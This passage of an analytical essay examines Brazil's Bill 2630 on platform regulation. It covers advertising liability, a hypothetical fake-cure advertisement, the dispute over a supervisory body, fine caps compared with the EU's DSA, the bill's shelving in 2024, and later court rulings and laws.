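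Silva wrote in his opinion that the chapter on advertising aimed at "bringing the treatment of this advertising closer to that of other media". In the 2020 debates, critics had complained that platforms were not held responsible for the advertisements they carried and that other mass media faced different rules. The comparison supports Silva's case less than it seems to, because the Superior Court of Justice held in 2007 that the consumer code places duties about advertising on the advertiser, not on the media company. Article 6(I) could therefore have treated a social network more strictly than a television station.

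A better argument is that a company has more control over advertisements than over ordinary posts. It signs a contract, takes money, helps select the audience and can review the content before it runs. It can also include the cost of claims in its prices. None of this applies to the millions of posts that people publish for free.

The Brazilian Report, an English-language news outlet, described Silva as clear in his belief that monetisation must come with liability. Article 6(I) was narrower, covering only content whose reach someone had paid the network to extend. It did not cover a popular video full of lies, even if the network profited by running advertisements beside it and sharing the revenue with its creator. An influencer's paid endorsement also fell outside the article, because the money went to the influencer.

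The timing was awkward too, because the identity checks would have started 90 days after Article 6. During those three months a network might have paid damages without knowing which advertiser to recover them from. (The Supreme Court's June 2025 ruling also treats paid content more strictly, but lets companies avoid liability by showing that they acted diligently and promptly.)

### An advertisement for a fake cure

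Suppose a seller posts a video on a large social network claiming that herbal drops cure diabetes and that patients can stop taking insulin. A 68-year-old woman believes it, stops her treatment and is hospitalized.

If a seller posted a video promoting a false cure but did not pay to boost it, Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet would normally still have shielded the network from a viewer's claim. The bill's Article 11 did not list false cures as illegal content. The network would have had to consider such videos in its risk assessment and mark the video if it recommended it to the viewer. The viewer could also have chosen a feed that did not use profiling.

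Now the seller pays 200 reais to show the video to people over 60 who are interested in diabetes. The network must check the seller's identity, label the video and add it to the archive. The woman can sue the network even if nobody has reported the video. She still has to prove that the video led her to stop taking insulin. Her advertising history could show that she received the paid version, but that evidence might be gone if she waited more than six months. Her case would also be harder if a neighbour had seen the advertisement and shared the video with her, because Article 6(I) left unclear what happened when the same content spread through both paid advertising and unpaid sharing.

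Article 44 gave companies 24 hours to obey court orders to remove content linked to the crimes mentioned in the bill. The fine ranged from 50,000 to 1 million reais for each hour of delay, and a judge could triple it for platform advertising. The bill did not mention the Penal Code's offence of advertising a secret or infallible cure, so Article 44 might not have covered a video advertising one.

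In the EU, the unpaid video is riskier for the network, which could lose its hosting exemption by ignoring a clear notice. The woman might then have a claim under national law. Payment makes less difference than in Brazil. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Google France* (2010) that a company does not lose the exemption merely by charging for advertisements. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), it held that a company can lose the exemption by taking an active role, for example by helping sellers optimise or promote their offers.

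The European rules, however, might have kept the advertisement from being aimed at the woman at all. Selecting people by their interest in diabetes probably involves profiling with health data, which Article 26 of the DSA forbids for advertising. Silva's text would have made it easier for her to obtain compensation afterwards.

### The companies' objections

The large technology companies found several of these rules unacceptable, according to the investigative news outlet Agência Pública, which lists joint liability for misleading advertisements, transparency reports and the "nationalization of advertising contracts". At a hearing in August 2021, Rebeca Garcia, a public policy manager for Facebook in Brazil, had warned against a very restrictive law and argued that transparency was not an end in itself and had to remain useful as problems changed. The annex is open to that criticism because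 it fixed a long list of data in the statute, but a regulation could have replaced it.

The objection that the bill would have exposed trade secrets is weak for most of the text. Articles 20, 21 and 25 protected them, and Silva repeated that assurance in August 2023. This protection may have been too broad, because a company could have called the weights in its ranking formula a secret to avoid explaining how it balanced its criteria. The advertising archive had no such exemption, so rivals could have used it to study the audiences a business was buying ads to reach. They would not have learned what the business paid, since Article 26 did not require companies to publish prices.

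The rules would also have affected small advertisers. Participants in the 2020 debates had welcomed boosting because it made advertising cheaper. Silva argued that the bill's user threshold protected start-ups, but the threshold helped small platforms, not the small businesses that advertise on large ones. A baker who paid 20 reais to promote a cake would have had to provide an identity document and appear in the archive.

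Article 6(I) could have made advertising harder for small advertisers, because a network liable for damages over any advertisement might have raised its prices or refused whole subjects. It might have turned away an honest nutritionist along with a seller of dubious herbal drops, or refused to boost a residents' group's accusation against a mayor. Still, a post stays online when a network refuses to boost it, so the threat to speech is smaller than if the network deleted it. Silva's text also required networks to list in their terms the content they would not advertise, and gave users the right to an explanation and a review when a network restricted their advertising.

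The companies had a stronger case against Article 29. A hotel in Lisbon that wanted to attract Brazilian tourists would apparently have had to buy its advertising through the network's Brazilian representative. In *Mitos e Verdades PL 2630 2020* (2022), the national newspaper association (ANJ) defended a similar rule from an earlier draft, but newspapers compete with platforms for advertising. Article 53 already required every company to have a representative in Brazil with full powers to answer in court and pay fines, so Article 29 would have added little protection for people harmed by an advertisement.

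## Who would supervise, and what became of the bill

Silva's text provided for fines, suspensions and emergency procedures but did not specify who would order them. He had removed the planned supervisory body just before filing the text, and in August 2023 the party leaders in the Chamber were still looking for a replacement.

### The body that Silva removed

In early 2023 Silva's own draft relied on existing institutions and on the companies to moderate their services, according to Rede Onda Digital. The government wanted to add an autonomous entity, for which CGI.br would have set the guidelines. A levy on platforms would have funded the entity. Under Article 43 of the DSA, the European Commission similarly charges the largest services for the cost of supervising them, up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide annual net income.

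The evangelical caucus did much to defeat the proposed supervisory entity, Congresso em Foco reported. The caucus's leader, Eli Borges of Bolsonaro's Liberal Party, said keeping the entity would amount to "Bible-phobia". Members feared it would act against people who commented on biblical passages about homosexuality, and some warned of a "parallel police". Lula's government did not want a fight with the evangelicals. On social media, Bolsonaro's supporters called the entity a "Ministry of Truth", according to Congresso em Foco's *PL das Fake News confira a íntegra do parecer do relator*.

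On 27 April, after hours of negotiation, Silva accepted that the Chamber would not vote for a new regulator. He still wanted the law to name a supervisor, because judges acting alone might interpret the rules differently.

The critics had a point, since the proposal lacked clear criteria for what the entity could do. But removing the entity did little for the preachers Borges wanted to protect. The duty of care still covered racism, and a company worried that a sermon might be illegal would have had no specialised authority to confirm that it was lawful.

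A new agency also faced a constitutional obstacle. Only the president may propose laws that create federal bodies and posts. IAB's *Parecer na Indicação nº 90/2025* (2026) applies this rule to a later government bill on competition. Bill 2630 came from a senator, and the government had sent its draft to Silva instead of introducing its own bill. The Supreme Court has held that a president's signature does not cure such a defect, so the first company fined could have challenged the agency's existence.

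### Anatel, the bar association and the courts

At the end of April, Silva said in Congresso em Foco's interview *Orlando Silva fala sobre o PL das Fake News* that a new supervisory body would be ideal but was no longer viable. He saw two remaining possibilities, either a department within Anatel, the federal telecommunications agency, or self-regulation by the companies, with the courts punishing violations.

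CGI.br objected that Anatel was not equipped for the supervisory role. Silva conceded that the agency's expertise was in telecommunications and broadcasting, but replied that nobody else had expertise in social networks either. If deputies chose Anatel, he wanted changes to its advisory council and executive structure, according to TeleSíntese's *PL 2630*.

Anatel, Brazil's telecoms regulator, wanted the supervisory role. Its executive superintendent, Abraão Balbino e Silva, told Congress's communications council on 7 August 2023 that 18 of the EU's 27 member states had chosen their telecoms or digital regulator to enforce the DSA. He also said that Anatel had received more than 10,000 complaints that year, most of them about services such as WhatsApp and Netflix, and that courts had asked it to carry out blocking orders during the elections. TozziniFreire's *Anatel* (2023) reports that ten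 days later the agency's president told a Chamber committee it was ready to regulate platforms. A separate proposal, Bill 2768/2022, would have given it that role.

The European figures are weaker evidence for making Anatel the supervisor than they seem, because in the EU the Commission has the main responsibility for the largest platforms, which were the ones Silva's bill covered. Passing a blocking order to internet providers also takes different skills from judging whether a platform has done enough about risks to an election.

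As a compromise, the digital law commission of the bar association (OAB) proposed a council on digital policy, with members chosen by the three branches of government, existing regulators and the bar itself. No president could have filled such a council with allies. CGI.br would carry out studies and write guidelines, and the companies would run a self-regulatory body.

At the same August hearing, whose transcript the Senado Federal published, Silva said the choice of supervisor was still unresolved. Deputies had criticised the autonomous entity, some colleagues preferred a reorganised Anatel, and others had taken up the bar association's proposal. He had discussed the options with Lira the previous Thursday. The party leaders were to choose, but they had not done so when Lira shelved the bill the following April.

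### What the filed text left in place

Several articles relied on an authority that the text never identified. Article 12 referred to "the body issuing the decision" to open a security protocol. Article 47 required an administrative process with a full right of defence before any penalty, but did not specify who would conduct it. The annex on transparency reports still required companies to describe measures ordered by the "independent regulatory body", evidently left over from an earlier draft. Silva wrote in his opinion on the bill that he had rejected other bills' proposals to create a regulator.

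The bill gave only one enforcement agency a specific task. CADE, the competition authority, was to stop platforms from abusing a dominant position in negotiations with news publishers.

CGI.br would have had a much wider role, but an advisory one. Under Article 51 it would have published the list of covered companies, issued requirements for risk assessments and criteria for security protocols, and analysed the companies' risk reports. If a transparency report was incomplete or an audit unsatisfactory, it could have made recommendations before an administrative case began. Article 52 would have given companies six months from the committee's guidelines to write a code of conduct with measurable indicators and submit it for validation. These codes would have set the deadlines for answering appeals over deleted posts and the limits on forwarding messages.

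The committee could not open a protocol, fine a company or demand its data, and the bill did not say what would happen if the committee refused to validate a code. It has 21 members, nine of them from government, and its legal basis is a 2003 presidential decree. Its mixed membership is better suited to drafting guidelines than to deciding cases against particular companies.

Outside auditors would have done some of the checking. Article 24 required each company to publish an annual independent audit of how well it had met its duties on systemic risk, illegal content and emergencies. The auditor also had to look for bias in moderation and examine how algorithms affected the visibility of journalism. A firm could not audit a company to which it had sold other services in the previous 12 months, or charge a fee that depended on the findings. The auditor had to say where it could not reach a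 conclusion.

Most of these conditions match Article 37 of the DSA, but the European auditors have better access. The DSA obliges companies to give auditors access to all relevant data and premises, and does not allow confidentiality to obstruct the audit. Auditors under Silva's bill could not demand access that violated trade secrets, so a network might have withheld details of its ranking system from them. A bad audit would have led to a recommendation from CGI.br with no specified recipient.

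Removing the autonomous entity could also have worked against the deputies who had demanded it, because the text did not rule out enforcement by a ministry. It left many details to regulation, which in Brazil the president issues by decree. If Congress had passed the bill as filed, Lula might have tried to assign enforcement to an existing body, perhaps even the Justice Ministry's consumer secretariat, which was already applying the ordinance on school attacks, though companies would have had good grounds to contest fines from an authority that the law did not name.

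### Independence in the European system

Under the DSA, each member state designates one or more authorities, which must act with complete independence and take no instructions from governments or companies. The Commission does not meet that standard, because national governments nominate its members and it also proposes laws and negotiates trade agreements. Barata and Calvet-Bademunt's objection that it is a political body therefore has some merit, although companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

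Brazil would have faced a similar problem with any of the agencies under consideration. The president nominates Anatel's directors, for example, although the Senate must approve them and they serve fixed terms.

### The size of the fines

Article 47 limited a fine to 10 per cent of a group's annual revenue in Brazil and, whatever the revenue, to R$50 million per infringement. For any group with more than R$500 million in annual Brazilian revenue, only the R$50 million limit mattered. A company earning R$10 billion a year in Brazil would have faced a maximum fine of R$50 million per infringement instead of R$1 billion. That is 0.5 per cent of its annual Brazilian revenue, or less than two days' worth.

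The EU's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, while Silva's text capped them at R$50 million per infringement. For a company with R$10 billion in Brazilian turnover and none elsewhere, the EU maximum would be R$600 million, or 12 times Silva's cap. If Brazil provided 5 per cent of the company's sales, its worldwide turnover would be R$200 billion and the maximum fine R$12 billion. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, roughly R$750 million, over its verification badges, advertising archive and treatment of researchers. Three infringements under Silva's text would have cost at most R$150 million.

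The bill did not define what counted as one infringement, but a duty judged on a company's overall effort seems likely to produce one breach rather than thousands. The same cap applied to daily fines, but not to the hourly fines for disobeying a court's removal order. At R$1 million an hour, a company that left one illegal post up for 51 hours past the deadline would have owed more than the maximum fine for neglecting systemic risks across its whole service.

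Suspension was therefore the penalty a large company had most reason to fear. Silva acknowledged the public outcry over earlier blocks of WhatsApp but thought the power to suspend was necessary to enforce the law. He set no maximum length for a suspension.

### The vote that did not happen

The Rio Times reported that government leaders wanted to vote on 2 May as planned until that afternoon, when they could not tell whether they would win. Silva asked Lira to take the bill off the agenda. Most party leaders supported him, but the opposition's leaders wanted to keep it on.

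An ordinary bill passes if more deputies vote for it than against it and at least 257 take part. The 238 votes for urgency might therefore have been enough, but a deputy could favour a quick decision without favouring the text. The next day Silva said that the Chamber had a conservative majority and that he would need conservative votes again, according to Congresso em Foco's *Para relator, PL das Fake News só passa se conservadores apoiarem*. The evangelical deputies had already got the supervisory body removed, but they remained among the bill's most active opponents. Because the bill named no supervisor, Silva also had no good answer if a wavering deputy asked who would hold the new powers.

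Payment for journalism caused a separate dispute. Article 32 required platforms to pay news companies for the content they used, and forbade them to remove news to avoid paying. A publisher qualified if it had existed for two years and had a physical address and a responsible editor in Brazil. Publishers could negotiate collectively, which mattered because they depend on platforms to reach readers, as Paula Miraglia, director of the news site Nexo Jornal, explained at the August hearing. But the article left the method of calculating payments to later regulation and did not specify whether a link counted as use.

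Silva decided to separate the payment provisions from the bill. Congresso em Foco reported that he considered them secondary to the platforms' business and thought the split would make both measures easier to pass. In August he called payment a controversial item that had slowed the bill, and hoped to add it to a copyright bill by the deputy Jandira Feghali.

Article 33 drew criticism because it extended parliamentary immunity to posts on social networks and messaging services. The Constitution already protects deputies and senators from liability for their opinions, words and votes. Opponents saw the clause as a privilege for politicians, some of whom were prominent sources of false claims. The clause was also unclear because it covered "political agents", a term the same article used for mayors and ministers, who have no such immunity. Its reference to the constitutional rule probably limited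 it to members of Congress, and it did not require companies to keep members' posts online.

### Google, Telegram and the authorities

On 1 May, the day before the planned vote, Google put a message against the bill on its search page. The Justice Ministry's consumer secretariat ordered the company to label the message as advertising and also publish arguments in favour, or pay R$1 million an hour. Google took the link down. On 9 May Telegram sent a message against the bill to all its users in Brazil. Justice Moraes of the Supreme Court threatened to suspend the service and, Brasil de Fato reported, made it publish a retraction.

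Silva accused the companies of giving the bill's critics more reach and of financing sites that lied about it. Congresso em Foco also reported that a trade association that included Meta and Twitter had sent deputies an unsigned text warning of religious persecution. The companies complained that Silva had not consulted them. He answered that he had met nearly all the large ones over a holiday weekend and had included some of their suggestions.

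Companies are entitled to campaign against a law, so the more serious complaint was that Google had used the search page most Brazilians rely on without marking its message as advocacy. The official response was also awkward, because a ministry whose government supported the bill had told Google to publish the case for it, and a single judge had decided what Telegram must tell its users. Opponents could cite both orders as examples of the censorship they feared. Neither order came from an independent body like the one opponents had just helped to remove from the bill.

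### The shelving in April 2024

On 12 May 2023 Silva still predicted he would find a majority, but the bill did not return to the floor. In April 2024 Elon Musk, the owner of X, accused Moraes of illegally blocking accounts. Three days later Lira and the Chamber's leadership removed Silva as rapporteur, according to Brasil de Fato's *Brazil’s delay on internet regulation bill fuels far-right hate speech*. Lira handed the subject to a new working group, which was free to redesign the text. Congresso em Foco's *Com anuência do governo, Arthur Lira recria grupo de trabalho* reported that the government consented.

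Musk's attack explains the timing of the decision better than the decision itself, since deputies had failed for a year to agree on the bill's substance. Silva objected that nobody could restart the debate from zero because "the controversies we have today will continue tomorrow". Lira appointed the group's members in June and gave them 90 days, but they produced no replacement.

### What courts and later laws took up

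The Superior Electoral Court had already issued a resolution in February 2024 containing the rule on immediate removal that Silva had left out of his text. The resolution also required an archive of political advertisements. Google responded by refusing political advertising in Brazil from May 2024. Silva's advertising rules might have provoked a similar withdrawal.

The Supreme Court's judgment of June 2025 is closer to Silva's text. It held Article 19 partly unconstitutional and made platforms responsible for systemic failures to deal with seven categories of serious illegal content. Six of them largely match Silva's list, including crimes against democracy, terrorism and the encouragement of suicide. The court left out breaches of public health orders and added human trafficking. Like Silva, it did not treat an isolated post as proof of a systemic failure. These similarities do not prove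 that the justices borrowed from him.

Unlike Silva's bill, the judgment applies without a security protocol. The court also told companies to adopt their own rules on complaints, appeals and annual transparency reports, but it created no supervisor and called on Congress to legislate. Individual judges now have to decide what counts as a systemic failure, which Silva had wanted to avoid when he warned about relying on the courts alone.

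Within weeks, two more events put regulation back on the agenda. The United States pressed Brazil over its treatment of American technology companies, and the YouTuber Felca published a widely watched video on the sexualisation of children online. In *Felca, Trump e fatiamentos digitais*, Görgen (2025) saw these events and the judgment as a "perfect storm" that might lead to broader rules.

Congress passed a narrower law, the Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent, which Lula signed on 17 September 2025 and which took effect in March 2026. It requires age checks and parental controls and bans the profiling of minors for advertising. Services must also remove content that violates children's rights after a notice from the victim or certain authorities, without a court order. The law grew out of a 2022 bill rather than Silva's report, though the bill's author, Senator Alessandro Vieira,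 had also written the original Fake News Bill. The new law's main fine uses the same formula as Silva's Article 47, 10 per cent of Brazilian revenue up to R$50 million per infringement, but the 2018 data protection law already contained that cap.

The children's law avoided the problem of who would supervise by giving enforcement to an autonomous administrative authority. Lula named the existing data protection authority, the ANPD, to that role by decree on the day he signed the law, and turned it into a regulatory agency through a provisional measure. Silva's text could have taken the same approach, but the evangelical caucus had refused to accept the words "autonomous entity" in April 2023.

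For competition, the government chose a different authority, CADE. Its Bill 4675/2025 would create a specialised body for digital markets there. IAB found no formal constitutional defect in the bill because this time the president himself had proposed the new body and its posts. The bill deals with market power and would not give CADE authority over illegal content or the risk assessments that Silva had wanted.
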